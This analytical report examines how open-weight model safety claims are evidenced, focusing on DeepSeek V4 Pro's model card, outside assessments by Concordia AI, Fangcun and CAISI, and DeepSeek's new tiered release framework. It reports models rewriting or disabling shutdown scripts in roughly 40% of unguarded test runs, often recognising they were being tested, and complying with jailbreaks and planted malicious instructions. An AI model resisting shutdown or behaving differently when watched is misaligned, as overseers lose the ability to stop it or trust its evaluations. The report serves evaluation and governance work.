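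A hub would not need to test every model and could start with chat models that exceed a certain number of downloads. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025, only 7.7% of which had received even one "like". Uploaders might train their models to pass a fixed public test, so the hub would need to change the requests regularly. It would also need to publish the actual rates, because users might mistake a pass for a guarantee. For all other derivatives, the hub could label any score taken from a parent model's card with the name of the model that the developer tested.

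The most workable arrangement is for the uploader to run a short comparison using the original developer's test, while the hub checks the most popular derivatives. Long chains of derivatives make it harder to decide who is accountable for harm, as Casper and colleagues point out, but each uploader can still answer for its own change. The cooking website can report whether its recipe training made Heron 2 less likely to refuse, even though it cannot vouch for everything a developer the size of Alibaba does upstream.

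## What outside tests add to developers' own evidence

A user who traces a copied safety score to its source may find that the original developer reported no safety tests of its own. DeepSeek, for example, reported none for V4 Pro, one of the largest open-weight models. The public evidence about that model's risks comes mainly from outsiders, including the US government and a firm that DeepSeek paid.

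### What DeepSeek published with V4 Pro

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 Pro in April 2026 and the finished version, V4 Pro 0813, in August. The preview's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), has sections on the model's design, training and performance, but none on safety. DeepSeek filtered the web pages in its training data to remove machine-generated text that could make the model worse. The report uses "domain-aligned" to describe behaviour that suits a subject such as mathematics or coding. The limitations it lists are the complexity of the design and two techniques for keeping training stable that DeepSeek does not fully understand. DeepSeek also surveyed 85 of its own developers and researchers, and 52% said V4 Pro was ready to be their main coding model. The April model card likewise opens with the model's size and its capacity for very long texts.

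The August release came with even less explanation. In *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, Willison (2026) reported finding no obvious announcement page, only the hosted model and, soon afterwards, the weights on Hugging Face. In a page also titled *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, the software company Unsloth reproduced the model card for its own copy of the weights. DeepSeek's card gives scores on ten ability benchmarks, instructions for running the model and an MIT licence. Like Alibaba's card for Qwen3.8, it has no safety claim, warning or safety test.

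One of the ten scores is relevant to misuse, though DeepSeek presents it as an achievement. The August version scored 83.3 on CyberGym, a test of hacking skill, up from 52.7 for the preview, and someone assessing the risk of cyberattacks would see that increase as a cause for concern. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 80.0 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.3.

### What Concordia AI found

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, to assess the August version of V4 Pro. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) came out in late November. The 84-page report covers 36 evaluations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). Sixteen tested the model's capabilities, thirteen tested its behaviour, and seven tested how well its safeguards withstood attack. Concordia compared the model with its April predecessor, two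 open-weight rivals (Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3) and OpenAI's closed GPT 5.6 Sol.

| Risk area | Main findings for V4 Pro 0813 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Can help users find and exploit software flaws, but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biology | Beats human baselines on some benchmarks and may help with tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work |
| Chemistry | Knows a lot, but does not match the strongest models on advanced reasoning or knowledge of hazardous compounds |
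| Harmful manipulation | Manipulates less subtly than its predecessor, and avoids persuasion on harmful topics more often than it did but less often than the other models |
| Loss of control | Has limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long, but sometimes prevents its own shutdown |

The model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas. Its safety had improved substantially since April, but its safety scores fell sharply when Concordia attacked the safeguards.

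Concordia found that V4 Pro was behind the best open model at cyberattacks, although a reader of DeepSeek's model card might think it was the best. In the card, V4 Pro scored higher on CyberGym than the only other open developer's model with a score. Both results can be correct, since skill at one kind of hacking task need not carry over to another. Le Monde Informatique reports that V4 Pro had trouble with long, complex attacks with many steps.

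The biology result also covers only selected tests. A model that beats people on them may still be of little use at other stages of making a weapon, and Concordia's researchers did not conclude that V4 Pro could help with every stage.

#### The shutdown test

The finding that drew the most attention came from a test in which V4 Pro worked on a task alongside a script that would shut it down when the task was done. The model rewrote the script to avoid shutdown in 40% of relevant cases without added guardrails and in 12% with them. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in one run the model changed the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and kept working.

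The 40% figure is the relevant one for people who run the weights themselves without adding guardrails. Concordia found that V4 Pro with guardrails was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models, but a company that downloads the weights cannot assume that this finding applies to its own installation.

Faisal points out that Concordia's summary does not give the number of cases, which affects how precisely the guardrails' effect can be estimated. The 95% interval for the 28-percentage-point difference would be about 5 to 51 points if each rate came from 25 cases, and about 16 to 40 if each came from 100. The guardrails would probably have helped at either sample size, but the size of the effect would be very uncertain with 25 cases per rate.

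Concordia reports frequent signs that the model knew it was being tested on the shutdown test and on another benchmark, Agentic-Misalignment, and advises caution in interpreting both results. Faisal reports such signs in 80% of unguarded shutdown runs.

Suppose that, out of 100 unguarded runs, the model rewrote the script in 40 and showed signs of recognising the test in 80. If all 40 rewrites happened in runs with those signs, the model never rewrote the script in the runs without them. If 20 of the rewrites happened in the 20 runs without signs, it rewrote the script in every one of those runs. The overall rate of 40% is compatible with both cases, so a reader who wants to predict ordinary behaviour needs separate rates for the two groups.

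According to Faisal, Concordia treats the result as an early warning and does not infer that the model intends to stay on. That seems right. A model that rewrites a shutdown script during a test has shown that it can, and a company that gives it access to its own controls should plan for that. The test does not show how often it will happen.

### What testing through an API leaves out

Concordia tested V4 Pro through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a hosted model. It describes the tests as "black-box", meaning that the testers saw the model's answers but not its internal workings. This method can include an unguarded test, because the host can switch off its filters. It would not normally include a modified-weights test, and Concordia's summary mentions none.

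The results therefore apply to the model as DeepSeek made it. Concordia warns that weak resistance to attack matters most when people run open weights without outside guardrails, and its tests without such guardrails justify that warning. But the assessment gives little evidence of what V4 Pro could do after retraining.

This matters most for the finding that V4 Pro's dangerous abilities are below the state of the art. Concordia checked its records for refusals that could have lowered the scores, but only further training would show how much a determined attacker could increase those abilities. A worst-case study like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss would cost much more for V4 Pro, which has many more parameters.

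Readers also have to assume that the hosted model was the same as the downloadable one. *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026), a post on the anonymous blog The AI Downside, reports that DeepSeek planned to send all requests for V4 Pro to a smaller model, V4.1 Flash, from 14 September. Concordia names the August version throughout, so it presumably tested before the change or reached the model another way. But an outsider who tried to repeat its tests through DeepSeek's ordinary service in November would have been testing Flash. Running a few of the same tests on the published weights would show whether the hosted and downloadable models matched.

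### Whether the developer's money matters

DeepSeek paid for the assessment, which gives readers a reason for suspicion. Concordia says the two agreed the fee in advance and that it did not depend on the outcome. It also says it designed, ran and interpreted the tests itself, and that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. These terms give the assessor more independence than those METR accepted when it reviewed OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, because OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication.

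A fixed fee removes the direct reward for a favourable report, but an evaluator may still hope to be hired again. Evaluators known for harsh findings could lose work to more lenient ones, even if no developer asks them to change a report. A paying developer also decides which models to have tested and when, so it could commission assessments only of versions it expects to do well. For example, a developer choosing this way might have picked the August version of V4 Pro, which was much improved.

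Readers have only Concordia's word for the contract terms. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that DeepSeek did not respond to the South China Morning Post's request for comment. Publishing the relevant parts of the contract would let readers check the terms. Concordia also says that the European AI Office selected it and 19 other organisations for a workshop on requirements for outside evaluators. This is evidence of Concordia's experience, but it has little bearing on whether DeepSeek influenced Concordia.

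The strongest reasons to trust the report are that it contains findings DeepSeek is unlikely to have wanted and that testers DeepSeek didn't fund found similar problems. Stan notes that the US research group FAR.AI had earlier called V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle in high-risk areas.

Fangcun AI, another Beijing-based group, provides a closer comparison. It tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that Fangcun used the public API and took no funding, free computing or private access from DeepSeek. It ran 34 evaluations and found the model safer than earlier V4 versions. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, compared with 2% when testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown. Fangcun, too, found that the model often appeared to recognise that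 it was being tested.

The 39% is close to Concordia's 40%, but that is partly luck, because the two groups tested different models and may have set up the task differently. Their agreement on other findings is more informative. Both found improvement since earlier versions, resistance to shutdown, and frequent recognition by the models that they were being tested. If DeepSeek's money had softened Concordia's report, an unpaid group would probably have found noticeably worse results.

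Fangcun's independence had a drawback, though, because a tester with no special access has to work with whatever the public service offers on the day. Fangcun tested from 4 to 25 October, but the version it named came out on the 17th. It may have spent the first two weeks testing older versions for comparison.

### Evaluations by the US government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has evaluated DeepSeek's models at least twice without being hired by the company. Its evaluation of the V4 Pro preview is the clearest example of an outsider checking a developer's claims, though those claims were about the model's abilities rather than its safety.

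According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, CAISI downloaded only the model from DeepSeek and ran it on cloud processors. It used the settings DeepSeek recommended and chose its benchmarks before it saw any results. Two of the nine benchmarks were not public. To check that its installation worked, CAISI first repeated one of DeepSeek's own tests, the science exam GPQA Diamond, and got the same score. The percentages below compare V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.6.

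| Benchmark | Tester | V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | DeepSeek | 90.1 | 91.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | CAISI | 90 | 91 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | DeepSeek | 80.6 | 80.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | CAISI | 74 | 79 |
| PortBench (translating software, not public) | CAISI | 44 | 60 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | CAISI | 46 | 63 |
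| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | CAISI | 32 | 46 |

V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6 or trailed it by a few points on the tests that DeepSeek had reported, but trailed it by 14 to 17 points on three that DeepSeek had not reported. DeepSeek may have chosen tests that suited its model, or the model's training data may have included questions like the public ones. CAISI's software and limits may also have suited V4 Pro less well, and CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other testers'.

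CAISI combined all the results into one rating, using a method from educational testing. The chance that model $i$ solves task $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $\delta_j$ is the task's difficulty. CAISI rescaled the abilities so that a lead of 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro rated 800, Opus 4.6 rated 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rated 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

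From these ratings, CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models. It contrasted this with DeepSeek's benchmark results, which made the model look about as capable as US models released only two months earlier. DeepSeek was more modest in *DeepSeek-V4*, where it estimated that the model was three to six months behind on reasoning. CAISI's results still suggest a larger gap.

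CAISI's own presentation was also somewhat selective. It illustrated the contrast with a chart of tests on which V4 Pro was behind. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro also scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on three mathematics contests and a science test that DeepSeek had not reported. CAISI did publish those scores, along with a finding that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks.

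The most useful result for judging safety is the hacking score, which CAISI estimated from a subset of the 285 puzzles. CAISI reported no tests of refusals or other safeguards in this evaluation. An outside test is independent evidence only about what it measures, so a company would be wrong to cite this one as proof that the government had checked V4 Pro's safety.

#### The choice of comparison models

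CAISI did test safeguards in an earlier study, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025). The study compared three DeepSeek models with four US models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

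Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, but their meaning depends on the comparison. Of the four US models, only gpt-oss has open weights. Outsiders can reach the others only through their developers' services, where filters may affect the results. The comparison is fair for a business choosing between a US service and a DeepSeek model run on its own computers, but less fair as a measure of how well each company trained its model. For that, gpt-oss is the more natural comparison, but NIST's announcement averages the US models' results, so readers can't see how gpt-oss did.

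The study also cannot show whether the weakness is limited to DeepSeek or to Chinese developers, because it included no open models from Meta, Mistral or any other developer. Later evidence suggests it is limited to neither. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) rated nine developers on benchmarks that include refusals of requests for weapons and cyberattacks. DeepSeek scored 31.6, close to the American company Meta's 33.9. The French company Mistral scored lowest, at 17.9, while China's Z.ai scored 59.3, ahead of Google. Yet SaferAI had found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks it was given, so outside evaluators can disagree with one another as much as with developers.

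CAISI also has a political mandate, since President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models. When CAISI published the 2025 study, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, called the subject "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". A government that wants its country's companies to win has an interest in the result, just as a paying developer does. CAISI chooses its tests before seeing the results, which protects against one form of bias. Readers would be better protected if it also ran the same tests on US open-weight models and published each model's result.

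A test is even harder to assess when the comparison models are unnamed. In July 2026 CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute published a joint study of Kimi K3, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One benchmark measured whether a model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Shen describes the US models as unnamed, and without their names a reader cannot repeat the comparison or tell whether the public can use those models.

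### Testing before and after release

Outside testers have more freedom with open weights than with a hosted service. CAISI published its results about a week after the V4 Pro preview came out, and DeepSeek could not close CAISI's account, add a filter halfway through testing or replace the model. Testers can also examine a model's internal activity, retrain the model and return to the same file years later, even if the developer has shut down its service.

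Many testers lack the hardware to run the largest models. Willison lists the August version of V4 Pro at 893 GB, so holding the file in memory would take at least twelve 80 GB processors. Retraining needs considerably more memory. Using an API is far cheaper, which is probably part of the reason Fangcun used one. A university laboratory could test a small model with modified weights in an afternoon, but it might never be able to run the same test on V4 Pro.

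The results also tend to arrive too late to affect the release. Concordia's assessment came out fifteen weeks after DeepSeek published the August weights. DeepSeek can use the findings to improve its next model, and companies that run V4 Pro can add guardrails, but DeepSeek cannot recall the August weights.

Developers can avoid this by inviting testers in earlier, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling. Stan reports that Tencent also worked with two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun, to test its Hy4 model before release. Developers can also launch a model as a service before releasing its weights. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July and planned to release the weights by the 27th, according to *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). The British and American institutes published their assessment on the 23rd, while Moonshot could still have changed its release plans. Ten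 days is enough for a preliminary test of hacking, but probably not for a study as broad as Concordia's. Moonshot had also made no known commitment to wait for anyone's results.

Even a timely test helps only the people who find it. Concordia published its assessment on its own website, but people choosing a model on Hugging Face will probably read only the model card. The August card, as Unsloth reproduces it, does not link to any outside test. DeepSeek could add a link in a single line, but it would not appear automatically on copies such as Unsloth's. People who download those would still have to know that the assessment exists and search for it.

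## What voluntary frameworks add to hub practice

On 3 December 2026, eight days after Concordia AI published its assessment of V4 Pro, DeepSeek promised in a frontier safety framework that its model cards would summarise test results, including results from outside testers, and give the reasons for each release. A frontier safety framework is a policy in which a developer states in advance how it will decide whether a powerful model is safe enough to release. Hugging Face does not require model cards to include test results or reasons for release, and the risk sections in its template are optional.

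### From a claim to a conditional promise

Under a voluntary framework, a developer names a risk, such as help with biological weapons, and sets a threshold, for example that the model must not outscore trained biologists on a certain test. It then tests the model and releases or withholds it according to the result. A claim like "Heron 3 is safe", which commits the developer to nothing, becomes "we release only models below this threshold, and Heron 3 is below it". Readers can ask whether the developer chose the threshold before seeing the score, whether the test was good, and whether the decision followed from the result. If the developer keeps the threshold secret, as OpenAI did with biology for gpt-oss, outsiders cannot check whether the decision followed from the result.

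Many of these frameworks go back to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later. The companies promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to say at what point a severe risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that point.

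Several Seoul signatories release open weights, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, IBM, Cohere, Nvidia and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI). OpenAI also signed, more than a year before it released gpt-oss. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cohere and OpenAI have since published frameworks. In the first version of its framework, Meta said it would not release a model it rated "high" risk until it had reduced the risk, and would stop developing one it rated "critical". DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign in Seoul, so DeepSeek's policy fills a large gap. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes it as the first Chinese framework written specifically for open-weight releases.

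### What DeepSeek promised

DeepSeek published a twelve-page summary of its internal policy. A day later the document was gone from the company's website, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). The article gives no reason for the removal, and DeepSeek may simply be revising the text. For now, the public record of the policy consists of saved copies and press reports.

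DeepSeek assesses each model in four risk areas:

- Cyberattacks, especially on a large scale.
- Chemical and biological risks, meaning that the model makes it easier to design, obtain, release or use a weapon.
- Harmful manipulation of large numbers of people, or of people who make very important decisions.
- Loss of control. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*, a report for the Beijing News, explains this as people no longer being able to reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. It includes copying itself, deceiving people, seeking power and resisting changes to its goals.

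In each area, DeepSeek's evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The second question matters because a model that can deceive people but shows no tendency to do so is a different case from one that does, as 刘 (2026) points out in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article for the business newspaper Yicai.

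They then compare the model with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the leading closed models, and place it in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Position in that risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, an unguarded test, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
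| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis showing a safety margin, documented internally, and approval by the ethics committee |

DeepSeek bases its red lines, the levels of risk it treats as unacceptable, on the second version of a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. 观察者网 reports that five kinds of red line cover the four areas, each defined by the setting in which people use the model, who might cause the harm, and what the model enables them to do. The first two offer little reassurance about a downloadable model, because anyone can use it and no company is monitoring its use, so the analysis has to rest mostly on what the model can do.

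DeepSeek approves downloads and hosted services separately, so a model that is safe enough for its website may still fail the conditions for open weights. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) from the Chinese portal Ifeng (凤凰网科技).

#### The new model card

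The fullest account of the documentation rules is by 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, written for the technology site Zhidongxi. DeepSeek promises a model card with every general-purpose model, and a technical report where appropriate. Between them, these documents must cover at least:

- The model's name, version, release date and provider.
- Its architecture, size, context length (how much text it can take in at once) and the kinds of input it accepts.
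- How people can get it, and under what licence.
- Its intended uses and known limitations.
- The data used in both stages of training, and how DeepSeek handled personal information in it.
- A statement confirming that DeepSeek evaluated the model under the policy. It must name the risk areas covered, summarise the results, including those of outside tests, and give the main conclusions and the reasons for release.

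DeepSeek's August card for V4 Pro had no safety test or warning, so the last item would be a substantial improvement. People deciding whether to download the model would also see a finding such as Concordia's shutdown result.

How much readers could check would depend on the summary. One that said only "evaluated in all four areas and found acceptable" might satisfy the rule, but the claim would remain a bare assertion. A summary with figures would provide reported scores, but nothing on the list would make them repeatable, because DeepSeek would not have to publish the test requests, the settings or the judge's instructions. DeepSeek could close much of that gap for chemistry and biology by adopting STREAM's reporting criteria.

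### One model in four risk areas

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek sets the tier for each area separately, without using an overall ranking. In an invented example, a developer tests a model called Heron 3 in each area on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher score means more danger.

| Risk area | Heron 3 | Strongest open model | Strongest closed model | Tier |
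|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 58 | 64 | 81 | L1 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 52 | 47 | 66 | L2 |
| Harmful manipulation | 70 | 61 | 69 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 31 | 38 | 55 | L1 |
| Average | 52.75 | 52.5 | 67.75 | |

Heron 3 is slightly better at manipulating people than any closed model, so it is L3 in that area, even though its average scores are barely above those of other open models and far below those of closed ones. The developer therefore cannot publish the weights unless the red-line analysis shows a margin, and the model's low scores for hacking and loss of control cannot compensate. The developer would also have to meet the L2 conditions for chemistry and biology.

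Real classifications will be harder because benchmarks give conflicting results. On CyberGym, the hacking test in DeepSeek's August card, V4 Pro scored higher than both Kimi K3, an open model, and Claude Opus 4.8, a closed one. A developer who relied on that test alone would have to place V4 Pro in at least L2, and in L3 if Opus 4.8 represented the closed frontier. Concordia's wider set of tests put V4 Pro behind the best open model at cyberattacks, which would make it L1. DeepSeek can influence the tier through its choice of benchmarks unless it makes that choice before seeing the scores.

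Concordia found V4 Pro's dangerous abilities below those of the best open models in every area. If tiers depend on ability, as Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes, V4 Pro would probably have been rated L1 in all of them. DeepSeek could then have released it without committee approval, even though it often rewrote its shutdown script in Concordia's tests. DeepSeek's evaluators also examine what a model tends to do, so the shutdown result might have led them to raise the tier or withhold the model. The accounts of the policy don't explain how a troubling tendency would affect the tier of a model with modest abilities.

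### A comparison that moves with the field

DeepSeek's tiers limit how far a release can go beyond other models. They are easy to apply because DeepSeek only needs to know which model did better, and they reflect the fact that an attacker can already download the other models. But a model's tier can fall as other models improve, even if the model itself doesn't change.

Suppose the red line for chemical and biological risks is 53 on the scale above. Heron 3 scores 52 and is L2, so its developer does the red-line analysis and finds it just below the line. A less careful company then releases an open model that scores 55. Heron's developer next finishes Heron 4, which scores 54 and is L1 because it is below the strongest open model. Heron 4 is more dangerous than Heron 3 and above the red line, but it qualifies for the ordinary assessment.

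The same thing can happen at the upper boundary. If a new closed model scores 85 for manipulation, Heron 3's score of 70 drops from L3 to L2, and its developer no longer has to show a documented margin in that area.

DeepSeek has partly anticipated this. 程 reports that its evaluators record each hazard's severity, likelihood, uncertainty, marginal contribution and cumulative contribution. The cumulative contribution should capture many small additions. DeepSeek also says it will not release any model whose remaining risk it considers unacceptable, so an attentive evaluator could stop Heron 4 despite its tier. It would be safer to make the red-line analysis compulsory at L1 too, at least whenever the strongest open model may itself have crossed a red line.

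A comparison that moves with rivals' models can also make the rules stricter. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private, and 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have both announced measures to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. If rivals release models that are weaker at hacking, DeepSeek's next model is more likely to match or beat the best of them, and so to need committee approval. DeepSeek would then face extra conditions because its competitors had been cautious, which would put it under some commercial pressure.

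### A margin that outsiders cannot see

At L3, everything depends on the safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally. ChinaTechNews reports that the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and has not committed to publishing the full analysis.

The size of a margin depends on what the developer allows for. In a simple numerical version,

$$m = R - (s + g + e)$$

where $R$ is the red line, $s$ is the model's measured score, $g$ is how much an attacker could raise it by retraining the model, and $e$ is an allowance for error in the test. Suppose the red line for manipulation is 80. Heron 3 scores 70, so a developer who ignores the other two terms will record a comfortable margin of 10. If retraining could add 7 points and the test could be wrong by 4, the margin is $80 - 81 = -1$, and the weights should stay private. The first developer could still write on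 the model card that it had documented a safety margin, and readers would not know what it had left out.

There are reasonable arguments for DeepSeek's approach. A benchmark score may miss something an expert would notice, such as how much practical skill an attack still needs. A detailed account of how close a model comes to helping with a nerve agent could also help someone make one. But neither argument justifies hiding the whole calculation, because DeepSeek could leave out the hazardous details and still publish the score, the allowances for retraining and error, and a summary of why its experts considered the margin sufficient. It could also let an outside body read the full analysis and publish an opinion.

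Chang and Hsiao report in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* that DeepSeek completed an internal evaluation of frontier risks without publishing the results. They also relay experts' view that the Chinese authorities' caution leads companies to keep such information confidential. If so, DeepSeek may not be entirely free to decide how much of an L3 analysis to publish.

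The approval process is internal as well. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts but doesn't have to. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek separates the teams that evaluate models from those that manage releases, which should protect evaluators from pressure. But the committee that reads their results includes people from the teams that build and sell the model. 刘 doubts that companies will reliably keep safety promises they wrote themselves when these conflict with commercial interests. DeepSeek could address this doubt by reporting how many models the committee has considered and how many it has delayed or refused.

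### Unguarded is not modified

DeepSeek requires a test of the model without its service's filters, because those filters do not come with the download. 程 lists this test among the L2 conditions, while 刘, 赵 and TechNode say it applies to every model DeepSeek plans to release with open weights. The broader requirement is much more useful, since people can also download L1 models without the filters.

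It would still leave out what happens after someone retrains the model, and none of the press accounts mentions a modified-weights test. Retraining could change the tier. Suppose Heron 3 refuses most biology questions even without filters and scores 6 on the chemical and biological test, which makes it L1. After an afternoon of training to remove the refusals, it scores 52, which is L2. OpenAI's gpt-oss made a similar jump, from 0% to above the expert baseline on one biology test. DeepSeek's evaluators may already get round refusals when they measure ability, since they treat ability and tendency as separate questions. If they do, the card should include that, so readers can tell whether the tier is based on the score with refusals or without them.

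At L2, DeepSeek gives priority to safeguards that keep working after release. That is the right priority for open weights, but few of its safeguards do so. DeepSeek describes three layers. The first is the model's training, including filtered data and examples of good behaviour, which further training can weaken. The second is the filters around the hosted service, which do not come with the download. The third is measures for open releases, such as publishing the model card, watching for public reports of problems, and setting a licence and use terms that cover the four areas of harm.

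The licence is the weakest of these. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek releases its weights mainly under the MIT licence, which permits any use. Chae and colleagues write that US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that users could reach only through a link, without clear notice. A separate list of forbidden uses might therefore bind hardly anyone.

Testing modified weights at L2 and L3 would fill most of this gap. DeepSeek could train one copy to stop refusing and another to do better in the riskiest area, then use the higher score to set the tier. The test would cost more for DeepSeek's largest models than it did for gpt-oss, but L2 and L3 should include only a few releases a year.

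### What the two indexes count

Two outside indexes compare how developers disclose and manage risk. Their December 2025 editions came out a year before DeepSeek's policy, so neither reflects it.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, checks whether a developer has disclosed each of 100 items, ranging from the sources of training data to whether outsiders could reproduce its risk tests. IBM, which publishes its Granite models openly, came first of thirteen companies with 95 points. DeepSeek scored 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18. IBM's result shows that a company can release weights and document them thoroughly, but the other four were able to publish weights while disclosing far less.

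The graders look for specific information. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives DeepSeek no points on how it acquires training data, although DeepSeek had written that it used web pages, e-books and data licensed from other companies. The keyword searches in the model card surveys would have counted those statements as documentation.

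The AI Safety Index is more a judgement of conduct. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. A panel of experts grades companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for preventing a catastrophe from very powerful AI), governance and accountability, and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek each received a D and Alibaba a D−. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+.

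Neither total measures the evidence behind a particular safety claim. A developer could gain transparency points by disclosing its energy use without reporting anything about refusals, or improve its safety grade by protecting whistleblowers. Someone choosing between two models needs the results for those models. The indexes are more useful for spotting what a company habitually leaves out. They cover only a handful of large developers, so they don't help with the fine-tuned and compressed copies that make up much of the hub.

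### A safety card for everyone else

DeepSeek's framework also does not apply to copies that other people fine-tune from its weights and upload, so no ethics committee reviews them. Chae and colleagues designed their safety card for any open-weight model on a public hub, whoever made it. The card is meant to cover where the model came from, how it was aligned, and how it behaves in tests that resemble real use, including tests run after later changes to the model.

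Their first design principle is that a model's heritage matters more than its capabilities, which reverses the emphasis of most model cards. DeepSeek's list of minimum contents covers training data and the reasons for release, but 程's account of it does not mention naming the other models that shaped a new one. The two approaches would work well together because the framework explains why the developer thought the release acceptable, and the safety card shows which earlier models might have passed on a fault.

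The quality of the answers would decide whether the card was any use. Heron 2 Kitchen, the invented cooking model that a website made from Heron 2, could complete all four parts in either of these ways:

| Part of the card | An empty answer | An answer that readers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Origins | "Based on a leading open model" | Heron 2, with the identifier of the exact files, trained on 20,000 recipe conversations, half of them written by a named larger model |
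| Alignment | "Aligned with human values" | No preference training since Heron 2, so any refusals come from Heron 2's own training |
| Testing | "Tested for safety: yes" | 40 harmful answers to 400 requests, with links to the requests, settings and judging instructions |
| Retesting after changes | "Compared with the base model: yes" | Heron 2 gave 12 harmful answers in the same test |

The answers in the last column would take perhaps a day's work, most of it on the test. They would show that the recipe training had made the model noticeably less safe. The answers in the middle column are true, but a reader learns almost nothing from them. The card's checkbox for comparing a changed model with its base could lead to answers like these, so it should have space beside it for both models' results.

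### Could a hub require it?

Chae and colleagues call for minimum disclosure requirements that apply to every developer, regardless of how popular its model is. A hub is well placed to impose them because it controls the upload page. Hugging Face, for example, could refuse to publish a repository until the uploader completes certain fields.

The main objection to making safety sections compulsory is that people fill in compulsory forms with whatever will be accepted. Even without compulsion, the surveys of model cards found empty sections and the same passages on ethics repeated across many projects. If Hugging Face required a safety section, it could soon have millions of cards with the sentence "This model may produce harmful content". The share of models with safety information would rise to nearly 100% without users being any better informed.

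A compulsory form could make documentation more misleading. A student who has run no tests might copy a reassuring sentence from the parent model's card because the form can't be submitted with an empty box. At present the student can leave the section blank, which at least doesn't mislead anyone.

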